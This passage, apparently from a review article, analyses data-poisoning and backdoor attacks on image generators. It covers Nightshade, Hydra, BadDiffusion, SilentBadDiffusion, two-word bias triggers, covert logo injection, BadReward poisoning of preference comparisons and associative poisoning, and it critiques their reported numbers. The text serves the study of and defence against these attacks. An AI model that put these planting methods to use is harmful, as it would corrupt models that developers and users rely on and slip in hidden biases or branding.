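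Wu and colleagues traced the spread to conceptual similarity, which they measured by comparing the clean model's pictures of each concept. The more a concept's pictures resembled those of the attacked concept, the more strongly the attack affected that concept. This agrees with the bleed-through results, although Shan and colleagues instead measured the distance between encoded words.

But the effect spread much further here. Nightshade left distant concepts alone, whereas an attack on cats changed trucks, probably because Wu and colleagues' first attack used only poison, with no clean pictures to preserve the other concepts. When they added a little clean data about dogs, requests for dogs, aeroplanes and trucks all produced normal pictures again, and FID dropped from 91.9 to 49.4. The attack on cats became only slightly weaker. Clean data about a less similar concept did not protect dogs.

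A careful attacker can therefore limit the spread but can't list every prompt that might reveal it. A small set of test prompts may also miss the remaining spread, especially if the tester relies on an automatic safety filter. Wu and colleagues cite a classifier that detects more than 90% of unsafe pictures in general but only 44% of hateful memes. Further fine-tuning didn't reliably remove the attack. After they taught the model an unrelated cartoon car, requests for cats still produced pictures more than 75% similar to the meme.

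### Many backdoors without implosion

If contradictory training examples cause implosion, an attacker who avoids them should be able to make hundreds of changes without breaking the model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with backdoors in *Awakening the Hydra*. In their scenario, eight attackers modify the same model one after another, as can happen when people share and adapt models online. Each attacker adds triggers that replace one object with another, up to 500 replacements in total.

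Hydra, a backdoor method, selects triggers that interfere little with one another and trains the model to behave normally when the right trigger is absent. With 500 replacements in Stable Diffusion 1.5, human raters saw the attacker's chosen object in 97.5% of triggered pictures. Ordinary prompts gave correct pictures 96.6% of the time, compared with 100% for the clean model, and FID rose only from 18.7 to 20.1. RickRolling, an older backdoor method, scored 62.7% on triggered prompts and 80.8% on ordinary ones.

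This suggests that the model can learn 500 new associations. The two attacks differ in whether the associations conflict. Nightshade trains the model to connect "dog" with both dogs and cats, while a backdoor leaves "dog" unchanged and gives a new meaning to "dog" plus a trigger, a combination that clean data rarely or never contain.

Hydra is a training-control attack, though, in which the attackers have full access to the weights and add extra goals to the training. When Wang and colleagues removed both the trigger selection and the special training, the share of correct pictures on ordinary prompts fell from 98.3% to 74.0% with only 50 replacements. Someone who can only add pictures to a dataset couldn't use the special training, so the result doesn't show that a data-only attack could plant hundreds of changes while keeping ordinary prompts working.

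Some of the numbers also look unreliable. The results for one rival method, EvilEdit, are identical to the last digit on all three test datasets. On ImageNet, Hydra's accuracy on ordinary prompts rose from 62.5% with 50 replacements to 91.6% with 500, though interference should have lowered it. Each human score is based on 100 pictures with one rater per picture, so differences of a few points mean little.

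### Nightshade in other hands

Wang and colleagues also ran Nightshade for comparison, a rare independent test of it. They counted an attack as successful only if the attacker's chosen object appeared in the picture. On prompts from LAION, human raters judged that Nightshade achieved this in 82 to 88% of pictures. This gives some support to the claim that Nightshade controls what replaces the original rather than just ruining it. But the comparison is awkward because the test was designed for attacks with triggers, which Nightshade doesn't use.

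Implosion was less severe here than in Shan and colleagues' own results, where their version of the attack reduced Stable Diffusion XL's output to near noise. With 500 poisoned concepts, only 57 to 59% of pictures for ordinary LAION prompts were correct, but FID was 21.6, not far above the clean model's 18.7. This suggests that the model often drew the wrong thing but still drew realistic pictures, an error that FID can miss.

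The two experiments used different models, amounts of poison and training orders, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Wang and colleagues' automatic accuracy scores also don't match their pass mark. They set it at the 25th percentile of scores from clean pictures, so about 75% of a clean model's pictures should pass, but they report that 95.9% did.

All of these Nightshade results come from models released in 2022 and 2023. Wang and colleagues tested Hydra on Stable Diffusion 3.5, from 2024, and it succeeded in 94.7% of pictures, but they didn't test Nightshade on that model. The older Nightshade results may not carry over to Stable Diffusion 3.5, which processes text and image together in shared attention layers instead of using the separate cross-attention that Ding and colleagues' theory describes. It also has a different image encoder, and Nightshade's disguise depends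 on fooling whichever encoder the victim uses.

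## Making a model insert chosen content

Users will notice if they ask for a dog and get a cat, so an attacker who wants to spread a logo or a stereotype needs a model that draws what users ask for and adds the logo or stereotype to it. The most direct way to get such a model is to take control of its training and change the loss function.

### Backdoors built into the loss

Salem, Sautter and colleagues (2020), in *BAAAN*, built backdoors into autoencoders and GANs. An autoencoder's loss normally measures the difference between a picture $x$ and its reconstruction $x'$. For some training batches, the attacker adds a trigger to the picture, in this case a small coloured square, and measures the difference from a target picture $x_t$ instead:

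$$\text{clean picture: } \mathcal{L}(x,x') \qquad\qquad \text{picture with trigger: } \mathcal{L}(x_t,x')$$

The target can be one fixed picture or an altered version of the input, such as its negative. The trained autoencoder reconstructs ordinary pictures but outputs the target whenever the square is present. On a dataset of celebrity faces, it reproduced a fixed target almost perfectly, and its mean squared error on ordinary pictures rose by 0.0008, from about 0.0027. An attacker who could only add pictures to the dataset could not plant this backdoor, because an autoencoder uses each training picture as both the input and the correct output.

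A GAN's main input is a list of random numbers, so Salem and colleagues put the trigger there. They set one number to an extreme value that ordinary random draws practically never produce. They then trained the generator network $G$ against two discriminators. $D$ compares its normal outputs with the ordinary training data, and $D_{bd}$ compares its triggered outputs with pictures the attacker has chosen. The generator network tries to maximise

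$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\log D(G(z))] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\log D_{bd}(G(z_{bd}))]$$

where $z$ is a normal list of random numbers and $z_{bd}$ is a list with the trigger. In one experiment, the GAN drew all kinds of faces normally but only women's faces after the trigger. On all three test datasets, the FID of the normal outputs stayed within about 2% of a clean GAN's.

The targets in these GAN experiments were all subsets of the normal data, so the backdoor only restricted the GAN to some of the outputs it could already generate. Users rarely choose a GAN's random input, so the attacker would usually have to supply the input containing the trigger. Mohus and colleagues describe *The Devil is in the GAN* (2021) as presenting another attack that alters the loss to tie a trigger to a target output.

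BadDiffusion and TrojDiff, two backdoors from 2023, apply the same idea to diffusion models, which also start from random noise. In outline, the attacker trains the model on two kinds of noisy mixture:

$$\text{clean: } z_t = \alpha_t z + \sigma_t \epsilon \qquad\qquad \text{triggered: } z_t = \alpha_t z_{\text{target}} + \sigma_t \epsilon + \rho_t r$$

Here $r$ is a fixed pattern called the trigger, and $\rho_t$ makes it stronger at noisier steps. The loss has a term for each kind of mixture. After training, the model turns plain noise into an ordinary picture and noise containing the trigger into the target. Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, point out that both attacks change the training data, the training objective and the way the model generates pictures. They add that a defender might detect the trigger because it shifts the average of the starting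 noise.

These attacks are precise because separate loss terms let the attacker specify what happens with the trigger and what happens without it. The attacker can also give more weight to whichever part the model learns too slowly. Sun, Rajan and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Bias Injection Attacks on Image Editing Pipelines via Hidden Cue Amplification*, used such weights to make an image model hide a very faint logo in its pictures. If a user later asks a separate image editor to add a car, the editor may turn the faint logo into a visible brand. Such a faint logo barely affects the average prediction error, so ordinary training would mostly ignore it. Sun and colleagues therefore gave each part $i$ of the picture the weight

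$$w_i = 1 + \lambda M_i$$

where $M_i$ marks the parts that contain the logo, and $\lambda$ grows as the logo gets fainter. Another term penalised changes just outside the logo. On average, 84.2% of attempts to inject a logo worked, and 48.1% of attempts succeeded from start to finish with commercial editors from OpenAI and Google. The attacker had no control over either editor. But Sun and colleagues tested only editing requests related to the hidden logo. In an earlier trial with a car maker's logo, the logo appeared in 45% of edits that added a car and 3% of those that added a laptop.

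Mohus and colleagues consider it unrealistic in many cases for an attacker to control training, because organisations often leave training to trusted providers who guard the process closely. An outsider without access to that process can't add a term to the loss function. Sun and colleagues describe an attacker who doesn't need that access, because they train their own copy of an open model and upload it for others to download. Training-control attacks are therefore a realistic threat to people who use finished models from strangers, but a much less realistic one to a company that trains its own.

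### Does a backdoor need control over training?

Mohus and colleagues go further and write that all existing backdoors in generators assume access to or control over the training process, because they require altering the loss or "pairing data". Changing the loss does require control over training, but pairing data need not, since anyone who uploads a captioned picture has paired a picture with a text. Their example of pairing was the traffic-light attack on a picture-editing model, which needs matching versions of a picture from before and after the edit. Text-to-image models, however, already train on pairs of pictures and captions, and several attacks on them have used only such pairs.

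Pan and colleagues tested whether the BadNets method, which had worked on classifiers, would also work on diffusion models without any change to the training. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model, on pictures from ten categories. They stamped a small pattern onto some pictures from nine of the categories and changed the captions to say that these pictures showed the tenth, garbage trucks. The genuine pictures of garbage trucks had no pattern. At a poison rate of 10%, the model responded to requests for a garbage truck as follows:

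| What the picture showed | Share of pictures |
|---|---|
| Wrong object, with the pattern | 54.0% |
| Garbage truck, with the pattern | 19.4% |
| Wrong object, no pattern | 0.5% |
| Garbage truck, no pattern | 26.1% |

FID on requests for the other categories hardly changed (22.91 for a clean model, 22.88 for the poisoned one). The second row of the table is surprising because no training picture showed a garbage truck with the pattern. The model seems to have learned to associate the pattern and the truck separately with the same caption, and then combined them.

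The pattern also appeared more often in the generated pictures than in the training data for the same caption. If the ten categories were equally large, poison made up $0.9/(0.9+1)$, or 47%, of the training pictures with the garbage truck caption. The generator drew the pattern 73% of the time. Pan and colleagues call this trigger amplification, and it became stronger when they raised the guidance weight, a setting that makes pictures follow the prompt more closely. This is likely because guidance exaggerates whatever distinguishes one caption's pictures from the rest, and the pattern appears under only one caption.

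A small diffusion model that the researchers trained from scratch on poisoned CIFAR-10 data also generated the pattern and wrong objects. Neither experiment produced a backdoor in the strict sense, because the effect appears for anyone who asks for a garbage truck, without a hidden trigger in the prompt. The experiments show that poisoned data alone can insert a chosen feature, but not that it can keep the feature hidden.

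Pan and colleagues also found that control over training made the attack stronger but wasn't necessary for it to work. They compared their data-only attack with BadT2I, which changes both the data and the loss, on 500 pictures of cats and dogs. At a poison rate of 10%, BadT2I inserted a chosen patch in 38.4% of pictures and the data-only attack in 24.8%. At 50%, the figures were 87.6% and 76.0%. BadT2I also had a slightly better FID at both rates.

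### Rebuilding a picture from its parts

SilentBadDiffusion is a data-only attack with a hidden trigger. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor*, imagine a copyright owner who wants a model to reproduce a protected picture so that they can sue its developer. The developer has kept the picture out of the training data, and a filter would catch any copies the owner added.

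Instead, the attacker splits the picture into about five elements, such as a character's wings or the background. The attacker puts each element into several new pictures and includes a short phrase describing it in their captions. Every caption is accurate, and no single poisoned picture closely resembles the original. The trigger is a prompt that combines all the phrases. Given that prompt, a model that is good at putting several objects into one scene reassembles the original.

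Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if a copy-detection model scored the similarity between the output and the original above 0.5. The closest poisoned pictures averaged about 0.44, slightly below the cutoff for a copy. The main experiments fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a few thousand clean pictures or fewer. At a poison rate of 10%, 33% of the triggered outputs counted as copies when the targets were Pokémon pictures and 48% when they came from the image generator Midjourney.

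The attack weakened quickly as the amount of clean data grew. The average number of poisoned pictures stayed at 118:

| Clean pictures | Poison rate | Outputs that count as copies |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.34% | 25.2% |
| 10,000 | 1.19% | 15.7% |
| 30,000 | 0.40% | 4.6% |
| 60,000 | 0.20% | 1.1% |

One reason could be that all the elements have to appear together. If there are five, and each appears independently with probability $q$, the whole picture appears with probability $q^5$. A fall in $q$ from 76% to 41% would then reduce the success rate from 25% to 1.1%. If this is the reason, the individual associations may survive dilution much better than the table suggests.

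A success rate of 1.1% may be enough for this attacker, who needs only one convincing copy for a lawsuit and can keep trying. If the rate were the same for every target, 264 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one copy. But the reported rate is an average over 20 targets, and the attack may never work on some of them. A court might also view the copying differently if it learned that the owner had planted the data.

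The title's claim that stronger models are easier to attack is based on five versions of Stable Diffusion, all from 2022. On Pokémon pictures, the success rate rose from 8.6% with version 1.1 to 32.9% with version 1.4, then fell to 31.4% with version 1.5. These models are closely related, and the experiment does not show that the trend continues with newer designs.

### Adding a stereotype with two ordinary words

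In *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors that add an unrequested attribute to a person or scene. The trigger is two ordinary words, such as a profession and an activity, that must both appear in the prompt. Many users would type both by accident, but a tester who tried either word alone might miss the backdoor.

The attacker uses other AI models to write prompts and generate pictures that show the attribute, then removes any mention of it from the captions. Each caption still describes its picture accurately, so this is clean-label poison. The training set contained 400 poisoned pictures and 400 clean pictures for each trigger word on its own. The clean pictures teach the model not to add the attribute when only one of the words is present. An attacker who controlled training could do this with an extra loss term, but this attack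 does it through the data and leaves the loss unchanged. The poison cost between $12 and $18 to make at 2024 prices.

When Naseh and colleagues repeated a single prompt 1,000 times, the attribute appeared in 74% to 100% of the pictures, depending on the attack. A more realistic test used 300 different prompts for each attack. The table shows how often the attribute appeared in clean and poisoned versions of Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 2:

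| Added attribute | Both words, clean | Both words, poisoned | One word, clean | One word, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bald head and red tie | 12.0% | 64.6% | 4.4% | 9.8% |
| Old age | 43.9% | 68.8% | 27.6% | 36.2% |
| Female | 8.6% | 68.5% | 15.3% | 48.8% |
| Yellow wall | 13.5% | 50.2% | 19.9% | 21.7% |
| Dark skin | 18.2% | 80.8% | 13.2% | 32.6% |
| Top hat | 6.9% | 47.4% | 6.6% | 9.9% |

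Naseh and colleagues state that the biases increase four to eight times, which is true of four attacks, but the yellow wall became only 3.7 times as common and old age 1.6 times. Old age had less room to increase because clean models already drew old people in 43.9% of the pictures for its trigger.

Some attacks were also much easier to notice than others. When a prompt contained only one of the two words, the yellow wall became 2 percentage points more common, while the share of women rose by 34 points. A tester who used one of those words could easily notice the change in gender. The clean examples for single words had limited these unintended changes but hadn't stopped them.

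The backdoors also survived more dilution than SilentBadDiffusion did. Naseh and colleagues mixed the same 400 poisoned pictures into training sets of up to 200,000, and even at a poison rate of 0.2%, the attribute appeared much more often than in a clean model's output. These models are now old, and researchers have since found ways to detect such backdoors. In *AutoDebias* (2025), Cai, Rahman and colleagues planted 17 of them with Naseh and colleagues' method and detected the biases with 91.6% accuracy.

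SilentBadDiffusion and the two-word backdoors both came out in 2024, more than a year before Mohus and colleagues published their claim. Both have real triggers and require no change to the training process, so the claim is wrong for text-to-image models. It describes the early backdoors in GANs, autoencoders and diffusion models fairly well.

### A logo that needs no trigger

The logo attack by Jang and colleagues has no trigger, so it doesn't fit the debate about backdoors. The idea came from an experiment in which the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL on pictures of the same toy in many places and styles, with captions that never mentioned the toy. The model then put the toy in every picture they generated, even when the prompt asked only for a cosy campfire scene.

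Because no caption named the toy, the model didn't link it to a particular word and treated it as something that pictures in general contain. If an attacker adds a logo to a share $r$ of the training pictures and leaves the captions alone, then for any caption $y$

$$P(\text{logo} \mid y) = r$$

as long as the choice of pictures doesn't depend on the captions. A generator that matched its data perfectly would draw the logo at rate $r$ whatever the user asked for.

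A logo pasted at random would be easy to spot in the training data and in the model's outputs, where it would look like a watermark. Jang and colleagues therefore automated the placement by teaching an image model to draw the logo and suggest where in a picture it would look natural, for example on a bag or a chair. They then repainted only that spot, in the style of the original picture. They left out pictures in which the logo repeatedly looked wrong, such as smooth snowfields, and favoured busy pictures where it was harder to see.

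To test whether people would notice, the researchers mixed 25 poisoned pictures with 25 originals and asked reviewers to judge one at a time whether each was suitable for training. The reviewers knew that some pictures might have been manipulated, but not which logo to look for. They rejected few of the poisoned pictures as manipulated, although all 25 contained the same logo. They easily spotted randomly pasted logos. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, rejected slightly more of the poisoned pictures than people did, but it rejected originals at a similar rate. It could therefore barely tell the two apart one by one, though viewing several pictures together can reveal the repeated logo.

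The poisoned model's pictures also matched their prompts about as well as a clean model's did, with a CLIP alignment score of 0.313 against 0.314. This is good evidence that the attack didn't damage the model, but it doesn't show that people would miss the logo, because the score barely changes with additions of this kind. On a second dataset of 78 tarot cards, which people use to teach a model an artistic style, similarity to the original style fell from 0.880 to 0.872.

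### The cost of reaching every prompt

Without a trigger, the attack needs many poisoned images. Jang and colleagues used 3,000 pictures from a public set of Midjourney images and measured how often the logo appeared in response to new prompts. They also tried two kinds of trigger. The first was a phrase that people often add to prompts to ask for high quality, which the attacker added only to the captions of poisoned pictures. The second was a common object, and the logo appeared only in pictures of that object.

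| Poison rate | No trigger | Common phrase | Common object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | – | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| 5% | – | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| 10% | – | 51.5% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 10.5% | 65.0% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 25.6% | – | – |
| 100% | 45.0% | – | – |

When poisoned captions included a trigger phrase that appeared in no clean captions, a poison rate of 5% produced as many logos as a rate of 100% did without the trigger. The trigger leaves almost no clean pictures competing with the poison, which would otherwise compete with every clean picture in the dataset.

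The attacker gives up reach in return, since the logo appears only for users whose prompts contain the phrase or object. The loss is smaller if the phrase is common. If a share $s$ of all prompts contains the phrase, and the logo never appears in response to the others, a poison rate of 5% would put the logo in $0.455s$ of all pictures. This equals the 10.5% that the attack without a trigger achieved at a 25% poison rate when $s$ is about 23%. A phrase that appears in a quarter of prompts would therefore put the logo in slightly more pictures, with a fifth of the poison.

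The results with triggers are probably less reliable than those without. Jang and colleagues generated 100 pictures per model and averaged the results without a trigger over eight logos. Every result with a trigger is a multiple of half a percentage point, which suggests that it is an average over only two logos.

Without a trigger, the model drew the logo only about half as often as the formula $P(\text{logo} \mid y) = r$ predicts. At a poison rate of 100%, every training picture had a logo, but only 45% of the outputs did. Part of the gap could come from the automatic detector, which misses heavily stylised logos. The model could also already draw millions of things without this logo, and a short period of fine-tuning may not override all of that. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, the stamped pattern appeared more often than in the training data, perhaps because guidance can exaggerate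 a pattern that belongs to a single caption but not a logo that appears under all captions.

The attack works on more than one model design. After training on fully poisoned Midjourney data, Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced the logo in 27.6% of its pictures, and FLUX, a 2024 model with a newer transformer-based design, produced it in 23.9%. Jang and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly, because the models differ in resolution as well as design.

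Logos also spread to models trained on the poisoned model's outputs. If half of the outputs had the logo, the next model behaved much as if it had trained on a 50% poisoned dataset. This suggests the logo would fade over several generations. If 45% of the first model's outputs had the logo, a rough interpolation from the table gives about 23% for the second model and less than 10% for the third. The logo could last longer if people preferred the pictures that contained it, or if the attacker kept adding poison.

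All of these results come from fine-tuning on small datasets, where one uploader can control every picture. Such poison rates are unrealistic for a model trained from scratch on web data, because poisoning a quarter of LAION-Aesthetic's 600 million pictures would mean putting the same logo in 150 million of them. Jang and colleagues' fine-tuned models were also trained on each Midjourney picture about 20 times, which gives a small dataset more influence than it would have in a single pass through web data. A trigger would lower the number of poisoned pictures needed, but the experiments don't show by how much, or whether the attack would work at that scale.

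### Poisoning people's preferences

Developers now often tune image models on people's preferences after the main training. People choose the better of two pictures for the same prompt, and training makes the model draw more pictures like the winners. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Illusion*, surveyed 14 popular image models and found no report of this practice before May 2025, but all the models with public technical reports since August 2025 use it. Their attack, BadReward, poisons the comparisons that people make.

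In one common method, a separate reward model learns to predict people's choices. It gives each picture $x$ a score $r(p,x)$ for the prompt $p$, and its training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(p,x_w)-r(p,x_l)\big)\big]$$

where $x_w$ is the winning picture, $x_l$ is the losing one, and $\sigma$ converts the difference in scores into a probability. The image model then generates pictures, receives scores for them and learns to draw more of those that score well. If the reward model has learned to favour strawberries whenever a prompt mentions fruit, the image model will gradually learn to draw strawberries. Another method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the image model on the comparisons themselves.

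In BadReward, the attacker makes a reward model favor chosen content without controlling the preference labels, which usually come from paid annotators. For a prompt about fruit, the attacker submits two pictures without strawberries, one noticeably worse than the other. Tiny changes to the better picture give it nearly the same image-encoder features as a picture of strawberries. Shafahi and colleagues used this technique, called feature collision, against classifiers. Honest annotators pick the altered picture because it looks better, and the reward model learns to score strawberries highly.

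In a small blind test, annotators preferred the altered picture in 91.7% of 120 pairs and flagged 0.8% of the altered pictures as abnormal. The poison also overrode preferences the reward model would otherwise have learned. For prompts about traffic accidents, a clean reward model scored the picture with blood higher in 25.8% of comparisons, while a poisoned one did so in 97.6%.

Duan and colleagues poisoned 2% of about 45,000 comparisons, or roughly 900 pairs. They tested six attack goals on Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, each with DPO and with GRPO, a method that uses a reward model. Across the 24 combinations, the chosen content appeared in 70% of pictures on average and in up to 96.9%, compared with about 7% for the clean models. On ordinary prompts, scores for prompt matching and picture appeal changed by less than 1%.

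Duan and colleagues compared BadReward with two attacks that poison captioned pictures, Nightshade and one by Naseh and colleagues. They report that BadReward did better than the stronger of the two in 7 of 12 cases and tied in one. But this count uses the better of DPO and GRPO in each case. When DPO and GRPO are counted separately, BadReward won only 8 of 24 comparisons. The result supports the claim that preference data are a workable target, but not that they are generally a better target than captions.

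One attempt, to make Stable Diffusion 3.5 draw cats in a flat anime style, failed. The style appeared in only 2% of pictures with GRPO and 16% with DPO. The clean model had drawn no cats in this style in 256 attempts. GRPO compares several of the model's own pictures and reinforces the ones with the highest scores, so it can't reinforce something the model never draws. DPO can learn from the pictures in the dataset, but Duan and colleagues suspect it also works poorly for styles far from what the model normally produces.

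The attack also requires more knowledge than a typical data-only attack. The attacker has to know which image encoder the reward model uses or, for DPO, which encoder the image model uses. An attacker could plausibly learn this when developers build on public encoders such as CLIP, but it is harder when developers keep their components secret. The attacker also has to get hundreds of pairs into the comparison set. Duan and colleagues assume this access instead of testing it on a real annotation platform.

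## Changing which features appear together

Associative poisoning, which Mohus and colleagues introduced in November 2025, changes only which features tend to appear together across many pictures. For example, a poisoned model might draw as many men and as many faces with high cheekbones as before, but give the high cheekbones mostly to men. Unlike a logo on a backpack, this change would not be visible in any single picture, and counting either feature alone would not reveal it.

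This attack changes only the training data and uses no trigger. In its main version, the attacker replaces some training pictures with other genuine pictures, so there are no altered pixels or false captions to find. The attacker has to know the dataset, including which pictures have which features, but doesn't need to know what kind of model the victim will train.

### Four groups of pictures

Any two yes-or-no features $F_1$ and $F_2$ divide a dataset into four groups. $P_{10}$, for instance, is the share of pictures that have the first feature but not the second. These four shares are the joint frequencies. The share of pictures that have one feature, whatever the other, is its marginal frequency. Associative poisoning adds an amount $\varepsilon$ to two of the groups and takes it from the other two:

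| | Without $F_2$ | With $F_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without $F_1$ | $P_{00}+\varepsilon$ | $P_{01}-\varepsilon$ | $P_{00}+P_{01}$ |
| With $F_1$ | $P_{10}-\varepsilon$ | $P_{11}+\varepsilon$ | $P_{10}+P_{11}$ |
| Total | $P_{00}+P_{10}$ | $P_{01}+P_{11}$ | 1 |

Every row and every column gains $\varepsilon$ in one cell and loses it in the other, so the totals, which are the marginal frequencies, don't change. A positive $\varepsilon$ makes the features appear together more often, and a negative one less often. The only limit is that no cell can fall below zero.

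In a dataset of $N$ pictures, the attacker replaces $\varepsilon N$ pictures that have only the second feature with pictures that have neither, and $\varepsilon N$ pictures that have only the first feature with pictures that have both. The first replacement lowers the number of pictures with the second feature by $\varepsilon N$ and the other raises it by the same amount. Neither replacement changes the number of pictures with the first feature, so both totals stay the same.

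### Creating and erasing a link

Mohus and colleagues use two measures of how strongly the features are linked. Mutual information (MI) compares each joint frequency with the frequency it would have if the features were independent:

$$\text{MI} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} P_{ij}\,\ln\frac{P_{ij}}{R_i C_j}$$

Here $R_i$ and $C_j$ are the totals of row $i$ and column $j$ in the table above, and $i$ and $j$ are each 0 or 1. MI is zero for independent features and rises as one feature becomes more informative about the other, but it doesn't show whether they attract or repel each other. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) does show this. It runs from −1 to 1:

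$$\text{MCC} = \frac{P_{00}P_{11}-P_{01}P_{10}}{\sqrt{R_0 R_1 C_0 C_1}}$$

The attack leaves the denominator alone, because it contains only totals. The numerator becomes

$$(P_{00}+\varepsilon)(P_{11}+\varepsilon)-(P_{01}-\varepsilon)(P_{10}-\varepsilon) = P_{00}P_{11}-P_{01}P_{10}+\varepsilon$$

since the four shares add up to 1. The correlation therefore changes in a straight line as $\varepsilon$ grows, wherever it starts.

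The first theorem says that the attack can create a link between two independent features. Any $\varepsilon$ other than zero changes the MCC and raises the MI. The proof for MI looks at its slope:

$$\frac{d\,\text{MI}}{d\varepsilon} = \ln\frac{(P_{00}+\varepsilon)(P_{11}+\varepsilon)}{(P_{01}-\varepsilon)(P_{10}-\varepsilon)}$$

For independent features, the fraction equals 1 at $\varepsilon=0$, so the slope there is zero. The slope is positive for positive $\varepsilon$ and negative for negative $\varepsilon$, so MI rises as $\varepsilon$ moves away from zero in either direction.

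By the second theorem, the attack can erase an existing link. Setting the new numerator to zero gives $\varepsilon = P_{01}P_{10}-P_{00}P_{11}$, and at that value both measures are zero. To reverse a natural link, an attacker has to move $\varepsilon$ past this value. MI falls as $\varepsilon$ approaches it and rises afterwards, so a drop in MI can mean that the attack is working.

Both theorems describe the training data. How much of the change reaches the output depends on how faithfully the generator copies its data.

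### High cheekbones in CelebA

Mohus and colleagues illustrate the attack with the labels for high cheekbones and for being male in CelebA, the dataset of celebrity faces. They take $\varepsilon$ to its maximum of 0.29, which empties one group completely:

| Group | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Women without high cheekbones | 26% | 55% |
| Men without high cheekbones | 29% | 0% |
| Women with high cheekbones | 32% | 3% |
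| Men with high cheekbones | 13% | 42% |

Both before and after the change, 42% of the pictures show men and 45% show high cheekbones. But the correlation between being male and having high cheekbones rises from about −0.24 to 0.94, and their mutual information rises from 0.03 to 0.57. High cheekbones originally appear on 31% of the men and 55% of the women, and afterwards on all of the men and 5% of the women.

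The attack replaces 70,170 of the 121,599 training pictures (58%), with 35,085 in each of two groups. Some of these replacements only cancel the natural link between the features. By the second theorem, the features become independent at $\varepsilon = 0.29\times0.32-0.26\times0.13 = 0.059$, so replacing the first 12% of the dataset creates no positive correlation.

### Colours and larger sets of features

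Some features vary continuously, such as the average amount of red in a picture. For these, Mohus and colleagues describe an attack that swaps values between pictures. If pictures $i$ and $j$ have values $X_i$ and $X_j$ of one feature and exchange their values of the other, $Y_i$ and $Y_j$, the covariance changes by

$$\Delta\text{cov} = \frac{1}{n}(X_i-X_j)(Y_j-Y_i)$$

where $n$ is the number of pictures. This is positive whenever the picture with more $X$ had less $Y$. The attacker sorts the pictures by $X$ and keeps swapping neighbours whose $Y$ values are in the wrong order. Each swap raises Pearson's correlation, the usual measure for continuous features, which reaches its maximum once both lists are in the same order. The means and variances stay the same because the values only change places.

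No such rule holds for MI. Mohus and colleagues proved that the same swap can raise MI in one dataset and lower it in another, depending on how common the surrounding combinations of values are. An attacker who looks only at the two pictures therefore can't know whether the swap will raise or lower MI.

To link more than two yes-or-no features, the attacker takes one pair at a time. For each pair, they sort the pictures into groups whose members match on all the other features, then apply the basic attack within each group. Because the other features are constant inside a group, their links with the chosen pair don't change. To make two features appear together less often, the attacker can swap the meanings of "yes" and "no" for one of them and use the same procedure.

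The number of groups doubles with every added feature. Ten features give 256 groups for each pair, with an average of about 475 CelebA training pictures per group, and 20 features give more groups than there are pictures. Mohus and colleagues proved that the procedure works in theory but didn't test it on a generator, because many groups would contain too few suitable replacements.

### What the generators learned

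The experiments used two generators that take no prompt: Diffusion StyleGAN, which is a GAN, and DDPM-IP, a diffusion model. All pictures were only 64 by 64 pixels. Besides CelebA, Mohus and colleagues used Recipe1M, a dataset of food photographs with lists of ingredients. For each attack they trained ten clean and ten poisoned models with different random seeds, then had classifiers label the features in the output. The table shows the average MCC:

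| Features | Generator | Clean | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| High cheekbones, male | GAN | −0.135 | 0.440 |
| High cheekbones, male | Diffusion | −0.063 | 0.161 |
| Open mouth, lipstick | GAN | 0.131 | 0.483 |
| Open mouth, lipstick | Diffusion | 0.018 | 0.201 |
| Vanilla extract, baking soda | GAN | 0.000 | 0.275 |
| Olive oil, eggs | GAN | −0.143 | −0.117 |

All six changes were statistically significant and in the intended direction. The last one is too small to matter much, since the negative association between olive oil and eggs stayed almost as strong as before. There are no diffusion results for food because DDPM-IP failed to train stably on the food images.

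The colour experiments went less well. Mohus and colleagues tried to strengthen or weaken the links between average red, green and blue values in CelebA. They replaced each picture with the closest match they could find, rather than exchanging values exactly. Of six attacks on the GAN, only the one that weakened the link between red and green had a significant effect.

They then tried three of the attacks on the diffusion model. Two weakened the link between a pair of colours, as intended. The third was meant to strengthen the link between green and blue but significantly weakened it, and the average amounts of both colours rose, so it failed at both manipulation and stealth. Strengthening these links is difficult partly because the three colours already rise and fall together in ordinary photographs, which leaves little room for an increase.

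### Why only part of the link comes through

If the experiments followed the worked example, the attack raised the correlation between high cheekbones and being male by 1.18 in the training data. The correlation changed by 0.575 in the GAN's output, about half as much, and by 0.224 in the diffusion model's, about a fifth as much.

Mohus and colleagues give two reasons. First, generators copy their data only approximately, and their training rewards realistic pictures more than exact statistics. Second, the classifiers that label the output make mistakes, which hide some of the real link.

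A rough calculation suggests how much the labelling errors could explain. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.923 for high cheekbones and 0.993 for being male. Under simple assumptions (bell-shaped scores of equal width and a cutoff halfway between them), it would label about 84% and 96% of pictures correctly. If both features are roughly evenly split and the errors are independent, the measured correlation is the true one multiplied by

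$$(2\times0.84-1)(2\times0.96-1) \approx 0.63$$

A generator that copied its data perfectly would then appear to have a correlation of −0.15 after clean training and 0.59 after poisoning. The clean GAN's −0.135 is close to the first figure, so labelling errors may account for most of its apparent shortfall. These errors can't explain the diffusion model's much lower numbers, because the same classifier labelled both models' pictures.

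The diffusion model also lost most of the natural link, which was −0.24 in the data but −0.063 in the output. It seems to have copied associations poorly in general, so its weak response to poison isn't evidence that diffusion models resist this attack.

Another cause is that the GANs didn't reproduce how often each feature appears in the training pictures. High cheekbones appear in 45% of those pictures, but the median across the 20 clean and poisoned GANs was about 21%. Two features with different frequencies can't be perfectly correlated. If 42% of the faces were men and 21% had high cheekbones, the correlation could not exceed 0.61 even if every face with high cheekbones was a man's.

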